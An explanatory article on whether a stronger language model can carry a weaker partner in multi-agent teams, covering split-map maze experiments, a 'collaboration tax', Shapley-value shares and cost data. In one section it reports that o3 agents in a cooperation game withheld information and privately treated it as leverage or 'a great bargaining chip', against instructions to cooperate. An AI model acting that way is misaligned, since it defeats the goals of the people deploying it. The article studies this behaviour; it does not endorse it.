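# Whether a Stronger Language Model Can Carry a Weaker Partner, and When Verbosity Helps or Hurts

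## Teams of language-model agents and partners of unequal ability

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps. It takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. Two or more agents can share a task by sending each other text, and they often run on different models, some much more capable than others. Researchers study whether a strong model can make up for a weak partner in these teams, and how the length and content of the agents' messages affect the result. This research is new, and a finding about two particular models can be out of date within a year because companies replace their models every few months.

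This topic is of practical interest because a growing share of language models' interactions are with other model instances, with one agent directing several others or agents reviewing each other's work (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*).

### What an agent can see

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide an agent into a model and a harness. The model turns text into more text. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs any tool the output calls for, adds the tool's result to the text, and calls the model again, without a person intervening between calls. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

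An agent's context is the text that the harness gives the model at a given step. The model has general knowledge from training, but its only information about the particular task is in the context, which has a maximum length called the context window. However capable the model is, the agent cannot use a fact about the task that never enters the context.

When two agents work together, the harness adds each agent's messages to the other's context. Each message is a turn. After ten turns, each agent has its own instructions, files and tool results, plus the ten messages. It does not have its partner's files, or anything its partner worked out but did not put in a message.

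Commercial tools work like this too. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an experimental feature lets a lead agent start several teammates. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate has its own context window. It loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the user has spent an hour explaining to the lead why one part of the code is fragile, the teammates will learn this only if the lead or the user tells them.

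### Where unequal partners come from

People who mix stronger and weaker models in a team often do so to save money. Claude Code lets the user choose a model for each teammate, and a sample request in Anthropic's documentation asks for four teammates on Sonnet, a cheaper line of models than Anthropic's Opus, to rework a set of modules in parallel. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, reports that in October 2026 a single agent at medium reasoning effort built a web application for an average of $1.22 on GPT 6 Sol and $4.08 on Claude Opus 5.5. The Sol applications passed 77.6% of their tests, and the Opus applications passed 91.5%. A user with a lot of routine work therefore has an obvious reason to give most of it to the cheaper model and keep the other for the hard parts.

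In other cases nobody chose the pairing. Google launched Agent2Agent, or A2A, in April 2025 as an open standard for messages between agents from different makers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks. Huawei uses A2A between the assistant on its devices and the agents inside apps, and shopping agents use it to deal with merchants' agents. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026 and that agents on different platforms can cooperate "without sharing internal memory". This protects each company's data but means the two agents share little besides their messages.

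Smaller encounters of the same kind are appearing in everyday software. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentions group food orders to which several people's agents can add, and Slack channels in which Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot work side by side. A company that uses its best model in such a setting cannot stop the other side from using a weaker one to save money. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment designed around this situation.

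The stronger partner on a task is the model that scores higher when researchers test each model alone, so the same model can be the stronger partner in programming and the weaker one in scheduling.

### Half a map each

A small example makes the remaining terms easier to hold on to. Two agents have to find a route across a grid map from a start to a goal, around walls. Each has a copy of the map that hides about half of the squares, and between them the two copies show everything. The first agent can see an open square below the start and would happily go that way. On its partner's copy the same passage runs into a wall one square further on, and on the first agent's copy that square is blank. (Davidson and colleagues used maps split like this in their maze experiment.)

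The obstacle is private information, a fact that only one partner can see and must put into words before the other can use it. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) describe the general case, in which the full information is *x* = (*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>). Alice observes *x*<sub>A</sub>, Bob observes *x*<sub>B</sub>, and the correct action *a*\* depends on all of *x*, so neither can reliably identify it alone. The paper's practical examples are robots with different sensors and coding agents that have read different files of a repository too large for any single context window.

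Agents can sometimes send each other everything they have, and on a small map they should probably try. But Shi and colleagues point out that limits on bandwidth, memory and context length often rule this out, and that a receiver may fail to work out the right answer even with all of the sender's information.

Partners also have to mean the same thing by the same words, and making sure that they do is called grounding. Davidson and colleagues show an exchange in which two copies of Grok 3, a 2025 model from xAI, failed to do this. One gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the other used (column, row). The mismatch wasn't obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both conventions. But (1,2) refers to a different square in each, so an agent can report its half of the map accurately and still send its partner into a wall.

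Researchers can measure a model's ability on this map in several ways. Its solo score is what it achieves with all the information and no partner. Davidson and colleagues took solo scores both with the complete map and with the two half-empty copies side by side in one context, which shows how much trouble the model has in piecing the halves together before any conversation comes into it. In self-play, two copies of the model get one half each, with separate contexts, and have to talk. A mixed team has the same arrangement, but its members run on different models. (Many papers call self-play "homogeneous" collaboration and mixed teams "heterogeneous".)

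A mixed team's score is hard to interpret without a self-play score, which measures how well two copies of the same model work together and which people tend to skip. Suppose the stronger model scores 90 alone and a mixed pair scores 50. The weaker partner may account for the drop, but two copies of the stronger model might also score only 55 once they had to communicate, in which case the weaker partner explains very little of it. Researchers therefore say that a stronger model carries its partner when the mixed pair does about as well as the stronger model in self-play, and they don't require the pair to match its solo score.

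### Why two copies can do worse than one

The drop from 90 to 55 is invented, but almost all of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested did worse in self-play than solo. The reason is not obvious, because the two copies have the same abilities as the solo model and, between them, the same information.

A single agent has every fact in its context from the start, while a pair has to select the facts that matter, word them, send them, and read them correctly. Suppose a route depends on eight private facts, and each gets across correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all eight arrive in only about 66% of attempts (0.95 to the eighth power). This calculation is crude, because partners can also repair errors through conversation, but it shows how a small loss per message adds up. Pairing two copies of the same model does little to prevent such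 errors, because the copies start from different contexts and can settle on different conventions, as the two copies of Grok 3 did.

Researchers noticed early that teams of agents often disappoint. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks, on models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 3, into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, gave six multi-agent systems the same tools and benchmarks as a single agent, all on GPT-4.1. At most one beat the single agent on average, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, though, and better models may not have the same problem.

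*Worse Together* is the best evidence that teams of language-model agents still did worse than a single agent in the autumn of 2026. Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen3.8-max, in 77 scenarios where several users want something from one shared resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had their own agent, and all the agents ran on the same model. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while an Opus 5 coordinator reached 64%. Claude Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%, and a Sonnet 5 coordinator 32%. The coordinator's lead was smaller where four agents had to get code changes merged before a deadline (92% against 81% for Opus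 5).

Lost information explains only part of this. Many agents in the budget environment never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four members to sixteen. No agent was responsible for deciding whose work came first. When the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users overtook the coordinator.

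Group food orders and bookings failed in a way closer to the map example. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the message about it was sent to the agent placing the order 94–99% of the time. But the agent often checked out before the harness had added the message to its context, so the request was in context in only 47–67% of cases. The final order honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context and 19–36% when it was not. Of the failed Opus 5 runs, 73% succeeded when a rule blocked checkout while messages were unread, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

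These agents worked for different users whose wishes competed, whereas the two agents with the map want the same thing. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the competing wishes rather than from conversation. Changing the instructions can also change the gaps. In a simulated clinic, adding three rules about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above their coordinator's 84.3%.

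Teams with a common goal and a clear leader do better, but they are expensive. Vals AI had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team, at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a team, the leader could delegate work to up to five subagents at a time. The score is the share of an application's tests that pass.

| Model and effort | Score, single agent | Score, team | Cost per app, single agent | Cost per app, team | Cost ratio |
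|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 2.5 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 5.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Most of the extra money was spent on sending the same text to the model repeatedly. Each subagent has its own context, with the specification and its work so far, and the harness resends all of this to the model at every call. At maximum effort, the Opus subagents read a median of 224 million tokens (short pieces of text) per application in this way, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Each set-up ran only once, on one kind of task, so the smaller differences in score mean little, though the differences in cost are more reliable.

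The teams in the Vals AI test did not measurably lower the score, unlike those in *Worse Together*. Researchers at Anthropic suggested a plausible reason in August 2026: agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and answer, but struggle when they work as long-lived peers, like the two agents with half a map each.

### The two questions

Suppose a strong model has one half of the map and a weak model has the other. The strong model may ask good questions, propose a clear notation and catch its partner's mistakes, but it learns about the other half only through what the weak model writes. Does the pair score about as well as two copies of the strong model, about as badly as two copies of the weak one, or somewhere in between, and what about the task decides this?

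The other question is when more talk between agents improves their joint result and when it makes it worse. Paliskara and colleagues also ran their teams without direct messages. In the budget environment, allowing messages raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 7% to 30% of the best possible total. In the clinic, where agents could also leave notes in shared patient records, it lowered the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%.

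## What it means for a stronger model to carry a weaker one

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) split 32 kinds of puzzle between two agents, so that each agent saw only part of the information and had to get the rest from its partner. The study paired two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Two copies of Sonnet scored 0.869 out of 1, two copies of nano scored 0.352, and a mixed pair scored 0.731. The mixed pair did clearly better than two copies of nano but worse than two copies of Sonnet, so Sonnet did not fully carry its partner.

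A mixed pair's score can fall in five places relative to its members' self-play scores, and a simple fraction tells them apart:

share of the gap closed = (mixed score − weaker self-play score) ÷ (stronger self-play score − weaker self-play score)

For Sonnet and nano this is (0.731 − 0.352) ÷ (0.869 − 0.352), or about 0.73.

| Mixed pair's score | Share of the gap closed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
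| Above both members | More than 1 | The two models achieve more together than either does with a copy of itself |
| At the stronger model's level | About 1 | The stronger model carries the weaker one |
| Between the two | Between 0 and 1 | The stronger model makes up for part of the weakness |
| At the weaker model's level | About 0 | The stronger model helps no more than a second copy of the weaker one would |
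| Below both members | Less than 0 | The two models do worse together than either does with a copy of itself |

A pair sometimes scores outside the range between its two members' self-play scores. In the maze experiment of Davidson and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower together than either did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and two of its partners scored higher together than either model did in self-play, though the margin was within statistical error.

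The fraction is unreliable when the two models are close in ability. If their self-play scores were 0.80 and 0.78, a mixed score of 0.76 would give a share of −1, even though a difference of 0.02 may be noise. The fraction also doesn't show absolute performance. If two copies of the stronger model fail most of the time, a mixed pair with a share of 1 does too.

### One score against three baselines

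Sonnet scored 0.945 when Sun and colleagues gave it the complete puzzles to solve alone, so 0.731 looks weaker by that comparison.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Mixed pair's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone, with all the information | 0.945 | −0.214 |
| Two copies of Sonnet | 0.869 | −0.138 |
| Average of the two self-play scores | 0.611 | +0.120 |

The first row helps someone who could give the whole job to one agent decide whether to split it. The second row shows how much is lost by having nano as the partner when the job has to be split anyway, and this comparison defines carrying.

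The third baseline is the average of the two same-model pairs. Suppose a company has equal numbers of Sonnet and nano agents to assign to two-agent jobs. Pairing each model with itself gives an average of 0.611, while putting one of each in every pair gives 0.731. Mixing is better whenever the mixed pair closes more than half the gap between the two same-model pairs. A paper that uses this baseline can report that the strong model pulls the pair up, while a paper that uses the first can report a heavy loss for the same pair.

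The mixed pair falls 0.214 short of Sonnet alone. The first two rows show that two copies of Sonnet already fall 0.076 short, so about a third of the mixed pair's shortfall is not due to the weaker partner.

### Tasks that need one member and tasks that need both

How far a strong partner can raise the score depends on how the task combines the members' work. Psychologists recognized this problem in human groups long ago. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, illustrate it with an invented experiment in which individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups beat the individuals, but anyone would expect four people to pull far more.

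The social psychologist Ivan Steiner dealt with this by first working out a group's potential productivity, which is what it would achieve by making the best possible use of its members. *Group size* (Jorgensen, 1973), a dissertation with Steiner on its committee, gives his formula, in which actual productivity equals potential productivity minus the losses due to faulty processes, such as poor coordination and low motivation.

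In Steiner's 1972 classification, a group's potential depends on the type of task. In an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the members' contributions add up. In a disjunctive task, such as many problems with a single correct answer, the group succeeds if any one member does, so the best member sets the potential. In a conjunctive task, the group succeeds only if every member does. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of roped climbers, who can move only as fast as the slowest member.

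Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent. If one correct answer is enough, the pair fails only when both models fail, so it succeeds 1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 96% of the time. If both have to be right, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time, which is below the weaker model's own 60% because the stronger model sometimes fails when the weaker one succeeds.

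The same arithmetic gives scores for two copies of each model, and the share of the gap closed follows from those scores. In the additive case below, each agent does separate work and the score is the average.

| Type of task | Two copies of the weaker model | Mixed pair | Two copies of the stronger model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | 84% | 96% | 99% | 0.80 |
| Additive | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
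| Conjunctive | 36% | 54% | 81% | 0.40 |

No agent in this table helps another or sends a message. If *s* and *w* are the success rates of the stronger and the weaker model, the share on a disjunctive task is (1 − *w*) ÷ [(1 − *w*) + (1 − *s*)], which is always more than one half. On a conjunctive task it is *w* ÷ (*w* + *s*), which is always less than one half. A share of 0.8 would therefore be good evidence that the stronger model had helped on a conjunctive task, but on a disjunctive task it may only mean that one correct answer was enough. The bottom row also shows why the choice between solo and self-play scores matters so much. Its 54% is below both models' solo scores but between their self-play scores.

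Independence is a strong assumption. If the 90% model failed only on problems that the 60% model also got wrong, the pair would reach 90% on the disjunctive task and 60% on the conjunctive one. If the two never failed on the same problem, the figures would be 100% and 50%. Sun and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the 99% for two copies of the stronger model is probably too high.

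Real groups also fall short of their potential. If *r* people each have a chance *p* of solving a problem, the disjunctive calculation predicts that the group will succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a National Academies review of research on human teams, reports that newly formed teams do not exceed this figure and generally fall well below it.

One reason is that a member can have the right answer without the group accepting it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe Torrance's 1954 study of US Air Force crews. Crews failed to adopt a correct solution in a tenth of cases when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. Such failures are less likely when a correct solution is easy to recognise once someone proposes it, which psychologists call a eureka effect.

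Finding a route on a map split between two agents is mostly a conjunctive task, because the route can fail if either agent misreports a wall. But Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck point out that a roped climbing party can do better than its weakest member would alone if the better climbers go first over a difficult passage, fix ropes and help the others up. A strong model can similarly help its partner by asking good questions and checking the replies, but it cannot catch a misread square if the error is consistent with everything else the weaker model has written.

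### The collaboration tax

Sun and colleagues define the collaboration tax by comparing a pair with its better member working alone. Let *v*({1}) and *v*({2}) be the two models' average scores when each has the full information and no partner, and let *v*({1,2}) be the pair's average score when each has only its own part. Then:

tax = max(*v*({1}), *v*({2})) − *v*({1,2})

The researchers tried to make this difference measure coordination rather than puzzle difficulty. They chose tasks that a single model could usually solve, and a program scored every answer from 0 to 1. They also let the solo model review its answer once, since an agent in a pair can reconsider whenever its partner replies.

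Their best check, which Davidson and colleagues had also used, was to give a single agent both halves of the puzzle. On mazes and other spatial puzzles, eleven models averaged 0.748 with the complete puzzle, 0.699 with the two halves in one context, and 0.426 when two copies of a model had one half each. A single agent could combine the halves fairly easily, and 85% of the loss on these puzzles appeared only when two agents had to combine them through conversation.

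In theory, the tax cannot be negative if the solo agent makes the best possible use of its information, because an agent with both halves could reproduce anything a pair did with them. Real models do not always use their information that well. On constraint puzzles such as scheduling and seating, two copies of Sonnet 4.5 beat a single copy, and so did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared with one.

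Sun and colleagues also describe the tax using cooperative game theory, which studies what players can achieve together. A game is max-superadditive if *v*({1,2}) ≥ max(*v*({1}), *v*({2})), meaning that the pair does at least as well as its better member alone. A positive tax violates this condition. The two statements are the same inequality rearranged, so the game-theory term adds no evidence, but it does state the standard clearly.

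Game theory also offers a way to divide the pair's score between its members. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the players could join the group. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula is:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = ½ [*v*({*i*}) + *v*({1,2}) − *v*({*j*})]

In the figures that Sun and colleagues use, Sonnet scores 0.869 alone, nano scores 0.352 alone, and the pair scores 0.731. Sonnet contributes 0.869 if it joins first and 0.379 if it joins second, raising the score from 0.352 to 0.731, so its average contribution is 0.624. Nano contributes 0.352 if it joins first and −0.138 if it joins second, lowering the score from 0.869 to 0.731, so its average is 0.107. The two averages add up to the pair's score, as they should.

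Both shares are lower than the members' own scores, which is a weak sign of how much the pair loses, although Sun and colleagues present it as evidence of that loss. The difference between a member's share and its own score is ½ [*v*({1,2}) − *v*({1}) − *v*({2})]. Because a pair can never score more than 1, both shares must be lower than the members' own scores whenever those scores sum to more than 1, however well the two work together. The scores of Sonnet and nano sum to 1.221, so Sonnet's share would have been only 0.759 even if the pair had solved every puzzle perfectly.

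The formula also doesn't support the paper's statement that the loss is "asymmetrically borne by the stronger partner". The paper proves that the expression for the loss is the same for both members, and here each loses 0.245. Nano loses far more relative to its own score. The useful fact is that the pair scored less than its better member.

The definition of the tax uses solo scores as the members' own, but Sun and colleagues use self-play scores to calculate the Shapley values. Sonnet scores 0.945 solo and 0.869 in self-play, and GPT-5, which they also paired with nano, scores 0.994 and 0.932. The Sonnet–nano pair does worse than its better member on either measure. But a self-play score is the score of a team of two, so it doesn't really measure what one player achieves alone, and the Shapley values lose their usual meaning.

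### Which model is the stronger one

These measures depend on which model is considered stronger, and solo tests and self-play can rank models differently. Davidson and colleagues found that o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini could both solve their mazes alone, but o3 did far better than GPT-4.1 mini when each was paired with a copy of itself. General rankings are an even less reliable guide to how a model will do in a team. Grok 3 did worse in the experiment than its smaller relative Grok 3 mini.

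*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows this with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks to complete, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes in a turn, and it keeps a copy of anything it sends.

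The agents are instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so it neither gains nor loses by helping. The obvious best strategy is to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that follows this strategy completes an average of 204 tasks. Copies of o3 completed 17% of that number, and copies of the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Judged by self-play, o3-mini is therefore the stronger model in this game, so the relevant test is whether it could carry o3.

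Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. Across eight models, all from 2025, they found a correlation of only 0.16 between performance in the game and ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But eight models are too few to establish much, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal between o3 and o3-mini is much firmer, because the gap was large compared with the variation over five runs.

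A low score could mean that the agents were unable to play well or unwilling to help. To separate the two, the researchers had software take over one side of the exchange. In one version, the software sent every request an agent needed to make, and the agents had to answer the requests and submit finished tasks. A low score here suggests that the agents held information back. In the other version, the software answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggests that the agents asked for the wrong things or failed to submit finished tasks.

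| Model | Normal game | Software sends the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

(Scores are percentages of the 204 tasks that the simple program completed.)

When another model answered their requests, copies of o3 asked for the right pieces and submitted their tasks almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, was good at answering but poor at asking, and GPT-4.1 mini was bad at both.

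Other evidence also suggests that o3 was unwilling to help. The agents wrote private notes each round, and 39% of o3's mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. When the researchers gave the sender a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it shared, o3's output nearly tripled.

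The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, although automating a job the agents might do badly should have raised the score or left it unchanged. Only 0.1% of its notes contained the language of withholding or leverage. The agents answered a smaller share of requests than before, but they also submitted only 61% of the tasks they could have completed, down from 95% in the normal game. The extra requests may have distracted them. Whatever the cause, this version of the game evidently measures more than willingness. GPT-5 mini is also hard to classify. Yadav and colleagues count it among the unwilling models, but spelling out the best strategy raised its output by 99%, while the bonus for sharing raised it by only 75%.

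No team in this game mixed different models, but the software acts somewhat like an ideal partner for half of the exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 31% to 86% when it no longer had to work out what to ask for, so a stronger partner that asked good questions might help it a lot. Better questions would help o3 little, because it could already work out what to ask for but did not reliably answer.

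## Mazes and puzzles in which both partners must agree

Two studies tested mixed pairs directly, on tasks that give each partner about half of the information. Davidson and colleagues published their maze experiment in November 2025 and revised it for a conference in October 2026. Sun and colleagues published theirs, which covers a wider range of puzzles, in August 2026. Most of the models in both studies date from 2025 and now have successors.

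### The maze experiment

Each maze is a 6×6 grid. About 30% of the squares are walls, and the shortest route averages 7 to 9 steps. The agents may describe the grid and discuss the route however they like, for up to 50 turns, but they can make only one move at a time, and both must agree on it. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The instructions also tell the agents that the game is timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged careful checking.

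Another language model, GPT-4.1, reads the finished conversation and lists the moves that both agents accepted. A program compares those moves with the full maze under many coordinate conventions and uses the convention most favourable to the pair. A pair is therefore not penalised for counting rows from zero or from the bottom, as long as both partners do so.

The main score is called the weighted outcome:

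weighted outcome = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance to the goal from the pair's last valid position. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair walks into a wall when it is 3 steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 0.625. A pair scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it never leaves the start. The score is negative if the pair ends farther from the goal than it started, so ending 10 steps away in the same maze gives −0.25. Davidson and colleagues separately report the success rate, which is the share of runs that reach the goal.

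About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when they worked alone with the complete map. Scores varied much more in self-play, where two copies of o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. The two pairs' success rates were 66% and 1%. GPT-5, the best model in the study, scored 0.99 in self-play and did almost as well on 10×10 mazes, so it lost very little by working in a pair when its partner was another GPT-5.

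### How the mixed pairs did

Davidson and colleagues ran each mixed pair at least 50 times. The table below gives some of their results, averaged over the two speaking orders, though which model spoke first often made a large difference. The shares of the gap closed come from the unrounded averages.

| Stronger model (self-play score) | Weaker model (self-play score) | Mixed pair | Share of the gap closed |
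|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (0.92) | Grok 3 (0.41) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grok 3 mini (0.90) | Claude Sonnet 4 (0.48) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 (0.99) | GPT-5 nano (0.38) | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| o3 (0.88) | GPT-4.1 (0.55) | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| o3 (0.88) | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.84) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
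| Grok 3 mini (0.90) | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (0.85) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (0.41) | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 (0.55) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36) | 0.36 | About 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (0.39) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36) | 0.30 | Below both |

The full results cover 33 mixed pairs. In 16 of them, the two members' self-play scores differ by at least 0.3, which is enough to make the share meaningful. Each of these 16 pairs scored between its members' self-play scores, with shares from 0.35 to 0.84 and a median of about 0.57.

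Davidson and colleagues conclude that the stronger model's self-play score is generally an upper bound. Among these 16 pairs, only Grok 3 mini with Claude Sonnet 4 matched it, scoring 0.90 when Grok 3 mini spoke first and 0.76 when Sonnet 4 did. Even in this pair, a strong model may not have been carrying a weak one, because Sonnet 4's self-play score probably understates its ability. Two copies of Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the instructions didn't forbid but the grading program counted as a failure. At other times the copies got stuck repeatedly confirming the previous move.

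As on any conjunctive task, some mixed pairs would score between their members' self-play rates even if the stronger model gave no help. Without help, a mixed pair's success rate could be no higher than the square root of the product of the two self-play rates, which is about 8% for o3 (66%) and GPT-4.1 mini (1%). The actual pair reached the goal in 52% of runs when o3 spoke first and in 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. The 1% is imprecise, but even a true rate of 3% would raise the limit only to 14%. So o3 helped its partner a great deal, although the pair still did considerably worse than two copies of o3.

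The individual shares are less certain than the overall pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 appear together in two of the published tables with different scores, perhaps from separate batches of runs. One set gives a share of about 0.2 and the other gives 0.5.

### Whether the weaker model sets a floor

A mixed pair can also do worse than its weaker model paired with a copy of itself. This happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was paired with GPT-4.1 mini, regardless of which model sent the first message.

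Whether the mixed pair did better than the same-model pairs depends on the score. It reached the goal in 10% or 7% of runs, compared with 4% for two copies of Flash-Lite and 1% for two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, so anyone who needs a complete route would prefer it. But when it failed, it ended further from the goal than the same-model pairs did.

o3 with GPT-5 mini is a better example. Each reaches the goal in about two thirds of runs with a copy of itself, but together they managed 54% or 59%, and their weighted outcome was also slightly below both self-play scores. The success rates have a margin of error of about ten points, so the shortfall could be partly luck. If it is real, it has little to do with a weak partner, since both models are good at the task.

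Davidson and colleagues also suspect that models work better with others from their own family. Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1 but improved a lot with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Flash is also much better than GPT-4.1 in self-play, so the comparison changes the partner's ability as well as its family. Other pairs fit the idea less well. Claude Opus 4.1 did little for Claude Haiku 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped Flash-Lite less than the weaker Flash did. The researchers connect this last result with Pro's short messages, which caused no trouble between two copies of Pro.

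### Why a veto does not rescue the pair

Both agents have to accept every move, so the stronger model can block any move it rates as bad. Davidson and colleagues were therefore surprised that pairs that included o3 did not perform close to o3's own level.

The veto has limited use because nearly every wall appears on only one partner's map. o3 can refuse to move into walls on its own map, but if GPT-4.1 mini reports a wall as an open square, o3 has no reason to object.

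The weaker model can also veto moves, which could protect the pair from walls that only it can see, but only if it checks its map before agreeing. Even strong models sometimes forget to do this. In one conversation between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one copy proposed moving down and the other agreed. The first copy, which could have stopped the move, checked its map only afterward. It found a wall at the new position and reported that they had probably lost.

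Even if refusals keep a pair from hitting any walls, the partners still have to combine their halves of the map in conversation to find a route. A mistaken refusal also makes the pair lose a good move, unless the other partner can argue against it.

Davidson and colleagues single out Grok 3 mini for doing this well. In one exchange, it proposed moving to square (2,2), but Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that its own map showed a wall there and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini had not seen the square itself, but it replied that Flash had earlier described it as open. Flash rechecked its map, said it had misread it, and accepted the move. Grok 3 mini could point out the contradiction only because the two models had shared their maps early and Flash had described the square correctly then.

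Challenges can also be wrong. In another conversation, Flash misread a wall on its map as an open square and asked GPT-4.1 to check again. GPT-4.1 kept to its own reading and suggested avoiding the square until they knew which map was right, which was sensible because neither could settle the dispute.

It isn't clear how much of Grok 3 mini's success comes from challenging its partners. It scored 0.86 with Flash and 0.83 with Sonnet 4, fairly close to its self-play score of 0.90, but 0.74 with GPT-4.1 and only 0.58 with GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini did better with o3 and GPT-5 mini, though their self-play scores are slightly lower than Grok 3 mini's. Perhaps a challenge helps only when the partner can reread its map correctly.

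To measure disagreement more systematically, the researchers had two language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairs. The partners disagreed about something in roughly half of the conversations. The odds of disagreement were 40% lower for two copies of the same model than for two different models. If a mixed pair disagrees half the time, a comparable pair of copies would disagree about 38% of the time. Pairs in which a weak model spoke first also seemed to disagree less, though this result was only marginally significant.

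When partners disagreed, the dispute was more likely to be about strategy or notation if the second partner was a strong model. The two models that labelled the disputes agreed only moderately on which ones were of this kind, so the exact odds are not very reliable.

Fewer disagreements are not necessarily good, because a weak model that accepts every proposal in effect gives up its veto, which is the only check on the squares that it alone can see. Davidson and colleagues measured how often partners disagreed, but not whether pairs that disagreed more reached the goal more often.

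### Thirty-two puzzles with one weak partner

Sun and colleagues extended the split-map idea from mazes to a set of 32 puzzles. Eleven are spatial, such as mazes with one-way streets or a third dimension. Eleven are relational, such as questions about a family tree when each agent knows only some of the parents. The other ten require an assignment that satisfies a set of constraints. In the scheduling puzzle, each agent knows when half of the participants are free, and the score is the fraction of meetings the pair schedules at a time that suits all required attendees.

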